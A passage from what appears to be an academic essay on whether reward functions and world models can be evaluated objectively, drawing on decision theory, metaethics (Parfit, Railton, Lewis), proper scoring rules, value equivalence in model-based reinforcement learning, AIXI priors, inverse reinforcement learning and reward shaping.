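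$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is a history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$. The discount may vary from step to step, so the result covers more than the fixed discount used in the hall.

Some quite ordinary tasks fail the fifth axiom. Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No Markov reward function makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others. The reason is easier to see in a smaller case that has the same form as another of their examples. A robot visits two rooms in turn and lights either a red or a green lamp in each, and its owner wants the colours to differ. Let the rewards be $r_1$ and $g_1$ for red and green in the first room, and $r_2$ and $g_2$ in the second. Then

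$$(r_1 + g_2) + (g_1 + r_2) = (r_1 + r_2) + (g_1 + g_2)$$

The left side adds the totals of the two policies she wants, and the right side adds those of the two she doesn't. If the wanted policies each earn 10, the unwanted ones also earn 20 between them, so at least one unwanted policy earns 10 or more. Discounting changes how much each room counts but not the argument.

Her preferences violate the fifth axiom, which allows a first step to weaken a later preference but never to reverse it. She wants the second lamp to be green if the first was red, and red if the first was green. Including the first lamp's colour in the robot's state solves the problem, because the reward in the second room can then depend on it.

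Abel and colleagues also wrote algorithms that take an environment and a task and either produce a reward function that expresses the task or report that none exists. They applied one to randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. Nearly every setting included sets that no reward function could express, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments but have no single reward function that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will operate in may therefore be unable to write a correct reward function.

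Whether a reward function expresses a given task is thus an objective question, and a computer can answer it for small problems. But someone has to supply the task, and the algorithms would work equally well for the owner's task and the neighbour's.

A goal can also fail the test without being bad. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a constraint can violate independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its expected safety score at zero or above. Plan A earns 5 with a safety score of 0, and plan B earns 10 with a score of −1, so the firm prefers A. Then it learns that a coin toss will decide whether it uses its chosen plan or keeps the taxis in the garage, which earns nothing and scores +1. On average, A now earns 2.5 with a score of 0.5, and B earns 5 with a score of 0. Both plans meet the constraint, so the firm prefers B. This switch violates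 independence, but plenty of people would think the firm's rule reasonable, at least if average safety is what matters.

### Whether rational agents must be coherent

Writers on AI safety often make a stronger claim for the axioms, citing "coherence theorems" that supposedly show an agent will pursue *dominated* strategies if it doesn't maximise expected utility. Such strategies leave the agent worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. The usual illustration is a *money pump*. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a penny each time to swap her drink for one she prefers. After three swaps she has the drink she started with and is three pence poorer.

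The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem shows that agents who violate the axioms of expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfying the axioms can be represented by a utility function, but their theorem is not about dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments are, but they are informal and depend on further assumptions, and Thornley thinks the one for completeness fails.

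Completeness rules out what he calls *preferential gaps*. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but it may well not, and then she has a preferential gap. In the money pump for this case, she turns down the egg and a dollar in favour of the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone. She ends up a dollar worse off, although neither choice went against her preferences.

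Thornley answers that she can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Because she refused the egg and a dollar, she won't accept the egg alone, so she keeps the album. He argues that this rule protects her from every money pump for completeness and never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can plan ahead.

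The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the axioms as requirements of rationality, with a money pump argument for each. But his arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so much of his defence depends on the case of the egg and the album. A defender of coherence can also point to losses that build up over several choices. Suppose the owner of a delivery robot cares about speed and safety but has no rate of exchange between them. One adjustment would add three points of safety and remove one of speed, and another would do the reverse. She can't rank either adjustment against leaving the robot as it is, so she may decline both, although together they would have added two points to both speed and safety. To avoid such losses over many decisions, it helps to trade speed against safety at a steady rate, and an owner who does so behaves as if she were maximising a weighted sum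 of the two.

Thornley's rule also avoids the loss here if the owner knows about both adjustments. If the second surprises her, Thornley would blame the loss on her lack of knowledge, not her preferences. This seems right as a point about rationality, although agents often have to choose without knowing what comes next. An owner who valued a point of safety at anything between a third of a point of speed and three points would accept both adjustments. So even if the defenders of coherence are right that she needs a rate, their argument does little to show which one.

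### Pain on future Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that some preferences are irrational however well they fit together. His example was a man with *Future-Tuesday Indifference*, who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care at all about those that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain next Wednesday, though he knows that the agony will hurt just as much and that nothing is special about Tuesdays. Parfit thought him plainly irrational, even though his preferences while planning can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, since a utility function can leave Tuesday's pains out of the sum.

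Sharon Street, who holds that reasons depend on what an agent already values, replied that the man seems less irrational once we imagine him in detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes two versions of him. In the first, his preferences change at midnight and he spends Tuesday regretting what he arranged. He is then in conflict with himself, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week, and what seems wrong may be the harm he does to that person. In the second, he stays indifferent throughout Tuesday. Street suggests that he might then feel his pain with the detachment of a monk on hot coals, without really suffering, in which case it is hardly irrational to schedule the pain for that day.

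The essay objects that the second man isn't indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because his pain had stopped bothering him. To separate the day from the suffering, the essay describes a machine that can produce the full experience of intense suffering on a Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday. He must choose between the machine and moderate suffering on a real Wednesday. If he chooses the Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses the machine, he no longer seems reasonable.

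This is a good reply to Street's second reading, because it removes the feature that made the man sympathetic. But its last step relies on readers finding his choice irrational, and Street can deny that it is, since the man makes no false prediction about how the machine will feel to him.

One might instead call his goal defective in the way a needlessly complicated theory is, because it contains an exception with no reason behind it. Scientists prefer simpler theories, other things being equal, but simplicity is a weak guide to goals because wanting to lose at Reversi is just as simple as wanting to win. At best, this standard would rule out goals with arbitrary exceptions and leave many others.

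*Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (Sobel, 2011) sets out a more direct argument from Parfit, that theories which derive all reasons from the agent's desires are false because they cannot account for the reasons we have now to avoid future agony. Sobel accepts that we have such reasons. The claim that these theories cannot account for them is harder to defend, because a subjectivist could say that the desire a person will have during the agony already gives her a reason today. If that reply works, even the badness of one's own future agony may depend on what one wants.

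### Facts about what is good

People who disagree about whether values are objective may still agree on what is good and bad. *The Many Moral Realisms* (1986) points out that realists and anti-realists can both say that the Nazis were really bad. They disagree about whether any facts make such a statement true. Parfit thought that such facts exist and that people can recognise some of them by reflection, much as they recognise truths of arithmetic. Peter Railton looked for them among more familiar kinds of facts.

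Railton (1986) argued in *Moral realism* that facts about value can help explain what people believe and do. In one of his examples, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He is dehydrated and needs clear fluids, and milk would make him feel worse. If Lonnie knew all about his condition, he would want his actual self to drink water instead. Railton held that what is good for a person is roughly what that person, if fully informed, would want his actual self to want.

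Zhuang (2025) describes two requirements for such facts. They must be independent of our opinions, and they must provide feedback, meaning that they affect our thoughts and actions when we interact with them. Lonnie's needs meet both requirements, so reality can correct his desires. Water would help him whatever he thinks about it. If he drinks milk, feels worse, and later finds that water makes him feel better, he may come to want water without ever learning why.

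A follower of Hume can accept all this by treating the milk as a mistaken means, like the kitchen without the kettle. But people don't always know which of their desires are means, and Railton's account shows how they can learn this from experience and so improve many of their goals. It doesn't show that everyone would end up with the same goals, because if people have different basic needs or feelings, their fully informed selves could want quite different things for them.

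Railton extended the account to morality by asking what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. He suggested that societies also receive feedback, since groups whose interests they neglect tend to become discontented and press for change. Critics reply that the neglect and discontent are enough to explain the unrest, without any fact about what is right. Free riders pose another problem. A free rider sees that an arrangement is best for everyone together, but does better for himself by cheating. His conduct can be wrong in Railton's sense, but that needn't give him a motive to stop.

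In 1977, J. L. Mackie argued for an *error theory* of morality: ordinary moral statements are false because they imply that some actions are wrong in themselves, whatever anyone wants, and no such facts exist. One of his reasons was that moral codes differ widely. He thought it more likely that people's approval reflects their way of life than that most societies perceive the moral facts badly.

Mackie's other argument is that objective values would be very strange. Someone can know the height of a mountain and be indifferent to it, but an objective value would have to give a motive or a reason to anyone who knew of it. People would also need a special faculty to detect it, because ordinary observation doesn't reveal that an action "ought" not to happen. Railton's facts avoid both problems, since doctors and sociologists can study them and people can know them without being motivated by them.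 But Mackie took guaranteed motivation to be part of morality. Parfit would reply that we know some truths about numbers without observing them, although mathematicians who disagree can usually check a proof, and people who disagree about values have no comparable method.

### Lewis on desires and beliefs about the good

If there were objective facts about goodness, and if rational agents wanted things because they believed them to be good, then a bad goal would involve a false belief. Goals would be open to correction after all, at least in principle. The philosopher David Lewis, who sided with Hume, tried to show in papers of 1988 and 1996 that the link between desire and belief cannot take one particularly simple form. He called it *Desire as Belief*:

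$$V(A) = C(A^\circ)$$

*Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell, 2017) uses $V(A)$ for how strongly a rational agent wants $A$ to be true, $A^\circ$ for the claim that $A$ would be good, and $C(A^\circ)$ for how probable she thinks that claim is. If she is 70% sure it would be good for the robot to be in the kitchen, she wants it there with strength 0.7.

Lewis assumed that learning that $A$ is true does not change how much she values $A$. If the robot turns out to be in the kitchen, this is good or bad news to the same degree as before. He also assumed that she revises her beliefs by the standard rule, which removes the possibilities that her evidence excludes and scales up the rest in proportion. From these assumptions and Desire as Belief it follows that

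$$C(A^\circ \mid A) = C(A^\circ)$$

so her confidence that the kitchen would be good must be the same whether or not she supposes that the robot is there. She might start out that way, but ordinary evidence can upset it. Suppose she thinks four possibilities equally likely, and then a reliable friend tells her that either the robot is in the kitchen or it would be good if it were.

| Possibility | Before | After |
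|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| In the kitchen, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not in the kitchen, but that would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not in the kitchen, and that would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the news, both sides of the equation are 1/2. Afterwards she is 2/3 confident that the kitchen would be good, but only 1/2 confident if she supposes that the robot is there. Desire as Belief now requires her desire to be both 2/3 and 1/2. Lewis concluded that she must give up either the thesis or the standard way of learning from evidence, and he thought she should clearly give up the thesis.

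Campbell quotes a philosopher who called the argument "a massive problem for realism about value". That seems too strong, since the argument depends on several assumptions that a realist can do without. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argued that desire should match the expected amount of goodness, not the probability that something is good. Decision theory allows this, and Broome thought followers of Hume and their opponents could both accept it. *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) strengthens Lewis's proof but suggests other ways to avoid its conclusion, such as using a version of decision theory based on what actions cause, or replying that the proof applies only to agents far more idealised than any real one.

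Huw Price proposed that a rational agent's desire for $A$ should match her confidence that $A$ is good on the supposition that $A$ is true. In the table this is 1/2 both before and after the news, so the contradiction disappears. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, found a different gap in the proof, which keeps the claim $A^\circ$ fixed while the owner's beliefs change. If the meaning of "good" depends partly on her state of mind, as the meaning of "here" depends on where the speaker is, then the claim itself can change with the news, and the two numbers can stay equal. Lewis had seen this possibility and thought it too easy, because nothing would then make $A^\circ$ the claim that $A$ is *objectively* good. Hájek and Pettit answer that plenty of serious theories do make goodness depend on the agent in this way. Their reply preserves a link between belief and desire, but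 it offers little help to someone who wants a single standard for everybody's goals.

Campbell argues that the proof is faulty. He shows that if Desire as Belief is true, the other rules Lewis accepted for desires imply that $C(A^\circ)$ equals the agent's confidence that something good happens, given $A$. The first and third rows of the table then could not vary freely, and the troublesome "after" column could never arise. Campbell acknowledges that Lewis had argued elsewhere that no claim can have a probability that always matches a conditional probability in this way. If Lewis was right, Desire as Belief would still fail, but for a different reason. That older argument is disputed.

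The version that matters most for evaluating goals is one that Lewis did not try to refute:

$$V(A) = C(G \mid A)$$

Here $G$ is the claim that something objectively good happens, and it is the same claim for every rational agent. On this view, two rational agents who started with the same beliefs and saw the same evidence would want the same things. Campbell suggests that Lewis didn't pursue the view because he thought it had no real chance of being true. But the view is consistent, so decision theory can't rule out that facts about the good make some goals right and others wrong, though it gives no reason to think that they do.

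### Knowing what is good and wanting it

A realist who got this far would still need a way to find out what is good and a reason to expect that an agent who knew it would act on it. Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, from 2012, bears on the second need. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions, such as the goal of being stupid, because an intelligent agent that pursued it would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which goals training is likely to produce.

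The thesis is compatible with moral realism. An agent might know every moral fact and have no desire to act on any of them, just as someone can know the rules of chess without wanting to play. Some realists would say that such an agent hasn't properly understood the facts or isn't fully rational. Bostrom can accept this under his definition of intelligence, because an agent that lacks moral understanding or full rationality in the realists' sense could still predict and plan extremely well. Even if the formula with $G$ held for every rational agent, an agent superhuman at losing Reversi would still be possible.

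For people who write reward functions, the missing motive may be a smaller problem than finding out what to reward. If an engineer knew what was good, she could reward it, and training might then supply the motive, if it worked as intended. To find out what is good, Parfit would have her reflect on cases such as the man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays. This gives confident answers about agony, but much less confident ones about most of what people want. Railton's proposal is easier to test, but she would have to ask people what they would want if they knew more.

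## How objective the scoring of world models is

To compare two world models that are wrong in different ways, engineers have to decide which errors count most and which situations to test, and trial results can't settle those decisions. Hume and Yudkowsky's contrast between goals and beliefs assumes that beliefs can be judged against reality by one standard, whatever anybody wants. The hall example seemed to support this, because the 10% world model beat the 40% model on the 100 trials and the calculation didn't involve reward. But the 10% model was exactly right, and world models used in practice almost never are.

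### Scoring rules that disagree

Two strictly proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose forecaster A gives two events a probability of 0.5 each, forecaster B gives them 0.999 and 0.28, and both events happen. Under Brier's rule, the penalty is the squared gap between forecast and result. A's total is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 and B's is 0.000001 + 0.5184, or about 0.518, so A wins. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is the negative natural log of the probability given to what happened. A's total is 0.693 + 0.693 = 1.386 and B's is 0.001 + 1.273 = 1.274, so B wins.

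Two events are very little evidence, but more data needn't remove the disagreement. Here are the average penalties on the 100 trials in the hall, with 10 slips, for the true model and two imperfect ones:

| Slip probability in the model | Average Brier penalty | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 25% | 0.113 | 0.398 |

If the wheels really slip 10% of the time, Brier's rule ranks the model that predicts a 1% chance of slipping above the one that predicts 25%, and the logarithmic rule ranks them the other way round. The average scores will be much the same after a million trials, so more data won't resolve the disagreement. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, although the true model wins in the long run under all of them.

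The disagreement has limits. Let $q$ be the true probability of a yes-or-no event and $p$ the forecast. For any smooth proper rule, the slope of the expected penalty as $p$ changes is

$$w(p)\,(p - q)$$

where $w(p)$ is never negative. The slope is therefore never positive below $q$ and never negative above it, so moving a forecast further from the truth in one direction can't improve its expected score. No proper rule ranks a 25% model above a 15% model in the hall. Rules can disagree about the 1% and 25% models because these err on opposite sides. For Brier's rule, $w(p)$ is 2 everywhere. For the logarithmic rule it is $1/(p(1-p))$, which is about 5 at a forecast of 25% and about 101 at 1%, so this rule is much harder on forecasts that come too close to certainty.

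The right weighting depends on how people will use the forecast. Suppose a slip scratches a door frame, the repair costs £1, and the owner can prevent the scratch by putting out a cushion. She does so whenever the forecast cost of damage exceeds the price of the cushion. If the cushion costs 5p per run, she goes without it when she uses the 1% model and loses 10p per run on average, but she buys it when she uses the 25% model and loses only 5p. At 20p per run she makes the same choices, so she still loses an average of 10p with the 1% model but now loses 20p with the 25% model. Which of these two models is better therefore depends on the price of the cushion, though the 10% model leads her to the right choice at both prices.

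Each price is equivalent to its own proper scoring rule, with all the weight at one threshold. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) mentions earlier work that built scoring rules directly from decision makers' utility functions, and notes that there is little research on how to choose among proper rules. In an example in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), two models swap ranks when a parameter that controls how heavily the rule weighs severe errors passes about 1. The paper recommends fitting the rule to the decision, especially when data are scarce.

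The choice of scoring rule can still matter when a forecast is close to the true probabilities. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) notes that strict propriety guarantees nothing, in general, about forecasts that only come near the best score. In practice, nobody knows the true distribution, so nobody can tell whether a forecast has reached that score.

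### Which situations to test

Engineers also have to choose where to run the tests. If the wheels slip 10% of the time on a dry floor and 40% on a wet one, a model that always predicts 10% is exactly right on dry floors, and one that always predicts 40% is exactly right on wet floors. Under the logarithmic rule, the 10% model has the better expected score if fewer than about 42% of the tests are run on a wet floor, and the 40% model does if more are. A model that predicts the correct rate for each floor would have a better expected score than either of them on any mixture of wet and dry tests.

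*More accurate models can be worse*, a 2021 LessWrong forum post by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled, gives another example. A villain steals a hungry tourist's map and replaces it with a long book that lists every resident's home but no restaurants or sights. The book contains far more information about the city than the map does, and a machine-learning model with the book's contents could well score better at predicting facts about the city than one with the map's. But the book is nearly useless to the tourist.

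The post's second example is meant to show that a more accurate model can be less useful on average over many possible goals, not just for one person's goals. The villain locks the tourist in a room that kills anyone who enters the wrong password, and offers to exchange the book for a whole library about the room. The library describes the saws and poison gas in great detail but omits the password, which was on page 152 of the book. Almost any goal requires getting out alive, so the library is worse for nearly all of them.

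Both examples depend on a villain who picks out useless facts. One reader gave a more ordinary example. Database programs use statistics about the data to choose the fastest way to answer a query, and more detailed statistics occasionally lead them to choose a slower one. Another reader objected that no model is "most accurate" in the abstract, because accuracy always means accuracy on some set of questions, and those questions should come from the agent's own decisions. The author replied that engineers in practice measure accuracy on a fixed set of samples and optimise for that. The two positions are compatible, and both require someone to choose the questions.

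For an agent that learns as it acts, the test data partly depend on the model, because its predictions influence what the agent does and sees. Carr's paper gives an extreme example, in which a yoga student's chance of managing a handstand equals her confidence that she will. Certainty of success and certainty of failure would both prove correct and get a perfect score, while a confidence of 0.5 gets a Brier penalty of 0.25 whether or not she succeeds. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer one of the two opposite certainties over the other, much as Yudkowsky said of goals. Carr argues that rational belief should follow the evidence instead, which might support 0.5, the least accurate of the three. This problem doesn't arise when a model predicts wheel slip, but it might when a model predicts people who read its predictions.

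### Models built for a purpose

If a model's quality depends on its use, engineers might do better to build the use into its training. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out what a model then has to get right. An agent that plans by estimating values mostly uses its model for one calculation, the Bellman update:

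$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big]$$

The Bellman operator takes the expected reward for the next step under policy $\pi$ and adds the discounted value $v$ of the state that follows. Two models are *value equivalent* if they give the same result for every policy and value function in a given set. An agent that plans with only those policies and functions would behave identically with either model.

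In the hall, let some of the slips carry the robot into a broom cupboard instead of the study, and let engineers choose between two imperfect models of what happens after "left":

| | Kitchen | Study | Cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Kitchen model | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| All-round model | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

An owner who gives a reward of 1 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere needs only the kitchen column. For her, the kitchen model is value equivalent to the environment because it gives "left" its exact value of 0.9, while the all-round model gives 0.85. But on 100 trials with 90 arrivals in the kitchen, 8 in the study and 2 in the cupboard, the kitchen model has a log-likelihood of −56.6 and the all-round model −38.6, so the model that is worse for her scores much better on the usual test. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that when engineers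 can choose only from a limited class of models, the one with the highest likelihood may not be value equivalent to the environment, even though another model in the class is.

A neighbour who wants the robot in the study should prefer the all-round model, because its probability that the robot reaches the study after "left" is off by 0.04, while the kitchen model's is off by 0.075. So the reward function can determine which world model is better, even though it played no part in the log-likelihoods. But a single model that serves both people must give the right probabilities for the kitchen and the study, and the probability for the cupboard is whatever remains, so only the true model will do. Grimm and colleagues show the same thing for any number of states. As the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models remain equivalent to the environment, until only the true model is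 left, provided that it was among the candidates. The true model is always equivalent to the environment, however few policies and functions the set contains.

Grimm and colleagues ran their experiments on small problems, including a maze of four rooms and a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They collected data by acting at random, trained models of limited capacity for either likelihood or value equivalence, and let an agent plan with each. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, and in the maze and a simple catching game the advantage was largest when the models had the least capacity. They think the same principle helps explain the success of larger systems such as MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model.

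### Tests that the true model can fail

Training a model on what matters for reward can also go wrong. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) examines a common method, sometimes called the MuZero loss. This method replays the actions from a recorded run inside the model, lets the model generate the states, and penalises the squared difference between predicted and recorded rewards.

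In Jiang's first counterexample, the agent ends up in one of two rooms with equal probability. Going left earns 1 in the first room and 0 in the second, and going right does the reverse. The true model samples a room at random, so half the time it samples the wrong one and its predicted reward is off by 1. Its average squared error is therefore 1/2. A false model always puts the agent in a third room, where either action earns 1/2. Its prediction is always off by 1/2, so its average squared error is 1/4. The false model therefore has the lower loss, regardless of the amount of data. But an agent that sees which room it is in and chooses the correct action earns 1 every time, and the false model values that policy at 1/2.

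The second counterexample has no randomness in the environment. The agent turns left or right 20 times, and only the last turn matters, earning 1 for left and 0 for right. A false model predicts the same rewards, except that it predicts 100 for turning right every time. Data from random turns will contain that sequence about once in a million runs, so the loss will almost never reveal the error, but an agent that plans with the model will turn right every time and earn 0. A likelihood test would do much better, because the false model also wrongly predicts that the agent's position depends on every turn so far, and the first right turn in the data would refute this.

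Another method has the model compress each observation into a summary and grades it on how well it predicts the next summary. If the environment is partly random, the model can lower its loss by producing summaries that are easy to predict. A high loss could then come from a poor model or from a good model of something unpredictable, and engineers can't tell which.

Jiang says that these losses may be sound under extra assumptions. Using likelihood also requires assuming that there is enough data, that the candidates include a good model, and that the data covers the situations the agent's policy will lead to. Still, the counterexamples show that a test of world models can be proved bad, because the true model should score best and doesn't. Checking a test of reward functions in this way requires first deciding which reward function should score best.

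### Actions the agent never tries

Every learner starts with some assumptions and may never gather the data that would correct them. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could produce. It gives each a starting probability, its *prior*, updates these probabilities as evidence arrives, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Environments with shorter programs get higher priors. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and nobody has found a natural choice of language.

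Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the choice of language hardly matters for some kinds of prediction but can matter enormously for action. When the task is to predict a sequence that follows a fixed rule, changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant, however long the sequence is. For an agent that acts, they construct a *dogmatic prior*, which gives a high probability to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it.

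Suppose the robot in the hall can return and choose again, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the robot is 91% sure that going right even once would end all reward. Going right is then worth at most 0.09. If going left is worth more than that, the robot will always go left. Nothing it sees on the left can change the 91%, because an ordinary environment and one where going right ends all reward would produce the same results there.

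AIXI's estimate of how well its own policy will do converges to the truth, but the prior determines what it believes about the actions it doesn't take. In a game that rewards each correct guess of the next binary digit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a policy that is right a third of the time, when random guessing would be right half the time. Leike and Hutter apply the same idea to a proposed measure of intelligence, an agent's average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a prior. With a suitable prior, an agent that does nothing gets nearly the highest possible score. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

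These priors are deliberately perverse, and Leike and Hutter call the languages behind them unnatural. Extra exploration also helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a time as if it were the real one. But one method that Leike and Hutter discuss, which approaches the best possible performance on average whatever the prior, takes actions that the agent itself expects to be very harmful or dangerous. An engineer who decides how much of this to allow is making a value judgement.

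### The same choices from different beliefs

Engineers can score a world model only if they know what it predicts. If they see only an agent's choices, they may struggle to separate its beliefs from its values. For example, two women could accept the same small bets on whether the hall floor will be wet tomorrow, even though they disagree about how likely that is. The first thinks it 50% likely, and a pound is worth the same to her on a wet day as on a dry one. The second thinks it only 20% likely, but a pound is worth four times as much to her on a wet day, when she has to take a taxi.

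| | A pound if the floor is wet | A pound if the floor is dry |
|---|---|---|
| First woman | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Second woman | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |

Each of them values a pound on a wet day exactly as much as a pound on a dry day, so they will accept and refuse the same bets. This is the problem of *state-dependent utility*, and it is quite general. Let $p(s)$ be an agent's probability for state $s$, and $u(s, x_s)$ the utility of the outcome $x_s$ that she gets in that state. For any other probabilities $q$ that are above zero in every state,

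$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(s,x_s) = \sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(s,x_s)\right]$$

An agent with beliefs $q$ and the utilities in the square brackets makes all the same choices. In the 1950s, the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive an agent's probabilities from her choices. He got a single answer by assuming that the value of a prize does not depend on the state in which she receives it. We can't tell from her choices alone whether that assumption is true.

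Proper scoring rules need a similar assumption. If someone pays the second woman according to the logarithmic rule, she will report the $p$ that maximises $0.2 \times 4 \ln p + 0.8 \ln(1 - p)$, which is 50%, although she believes 20%.

The forecasts can still be tested against reality. If the floor is wet on half of all days, 50% is the better forecast, whoever believes it. But it is hard to find out what the second woman believes. Richens and colleagues could recover world models from agents' choices because they had given the agents their goals, so only the world models were unknown.

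### Whether more data ends the disagreement

Differences in starting beliefs often shrink as evidence accumulates. Suppose two observers see the same growing stream of data, update by Bayes' rule, and agree at the start about which events have probability zero, including events that concern the whole infinite stream. *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, proves that each observer should then be certain that their probabilities for the rest of the stream will grow arbitrarily close.

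Suppose one engineer starts as if she had already seen 1 slip in 10 trials, and another as if he had seen 8 in 10. Their first forecasts are 10% and 80%. After 100 real trials with 10 slips, their forecasts are 11/110 (10%) and 18/110 (about 16%). After 1,000 trials with 100 slips, they are 10% and 10.7%. A colleague who was certain from the start that the rate was exactly 40% would never change his forecast, but his certainty violates the condition about probabilities of zero.

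The theorem doesn't establish how long merging takes, and it covers only the data that arrive. A dogmatic robot and an open-minded observer may come to agree about everything on the left while still disagreeing about the right. The theorem also doesn't determine which scoring rule or tests to use. If engineers are limited to a small model, they may have to choose between the kitchen model and the all-round one even when they agree completely about the true probabilities.

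Observation alone can't rank imperfect world models, because their ranking partly depends on what people want from them. But the true probabilities do at least as well as any others under every proper scoring rule, on every set of tests and for every purpose, if an agent is able to use them. The owner and the neighbour would both be glad to have them. In the hall example, no reward function is best for both of them, because the one that suits the owner best is the worst possible for the neighbour.

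No theorem like Blackwell and Dubins's is known for goals. If the owner and the neighbour watch the same 1,000 trials, their estimates of the slip rate will converge, but their wishes may not change. Even if each of them is unsure which room is the right one to want, the trials can't help, because the record is equally probable whichever room is right. For their opinions about the right goal to merge, they would need evidence whose probability depends on which goal is right. A person's choices and ratings do provide such evidence on the narrower question of what that person wants, and observers could come to agree on the answer if different wishes would lead to different choices.

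## Proofs about what behaviour and feedback reveal of a reward function

Suppose the owner steers the robot with a remote control that has two buttons, left and right, while an engineer takes notes to find out which room she wants. Researchers call inferring a reward function from such behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*, because it starts with a policy and looks for a reward function, while reinforcement learning does the reverse. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described the set of all reward functions that make an observed policy optimal.

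A reward of zero everywhere always belongs to that set, because every policy then has a return of 0 and is optimal. Let $k$ be the owner's reward for the kitchen and $t$ her reward for the study. Pressing left returns $0.9k + 0.1t$ on average and pressing right returns $0.1k + 0.9t$, so always pressing left is optimal exactly when $k$ is at least as large as $t$. Seeing her always press left therefore rules out rewards of 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the study, which the 100 trials could not rule out. Kitchen and study rewards of 1 and 0, 100 and 99, or 0 and 0 all remain possible.

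If she sometimes presses the wrong button, her mistakes carry more information. A common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose the better option more often when more is at stake. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model with expected returns in place of scores and an extra factor $\beta$:

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(Q_{\text{left}} - Q_{\text{right}})}}$$

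$Q_{\text{left}}$ is the return she can expect after pressing left, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better button. Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and she presses left 80 times out of 100. If she has the kitchen reward, the probability of "left" is 83% and her choices have a log-likelihood of −50.4. If she has the study reward, the probability is 17% and the log-likelihood is −146.4. The engineer can therefore score a reward function against a person's choices, just as he can score a world model against wheel slips. But the score depends on the formula, and some rival reward functions get exactly the same score however long he watches.

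### Reward shaping

One family of rivals comes from reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 which terms a designer can add without changing the best policy. As Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains, the designer chooses a number $\Phi(s)$ for every state, its *potential*, and gives the agent an extra reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

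$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the robot starts at a charging dock one step from the hall, its wheels don't slip, the discount is 0.9, and it gets a reward of 1 for entering the kitchen. The trip from the dock through the hall to the kitchen has a return of 0.9. To reward the robot for leaving the dock, the designer gives the hall a potential of 1 and everywhere else 0. Entering the hall now adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 1. The trip's return is 0.9 + 0.9 × (1 − 1) = 0.9, the same as before.

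A designer might include the 0.9 reward for entering the hall but forget the penalty for leaving. The trip to the kitchen would then return 1.8, but shuttling between the dock and the hall forever would return 0.9 + 0.729 + 0.590 + …, or about 4.74, so the robot would never reach the kitchen. With the penalty included, each round trip gains 0.9 for entering the hall and loses 1 for leaving it. The discount reduces that loss to 0.9, so the round trip earns nothing.

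The same cancellation happens along any course of behaviour:

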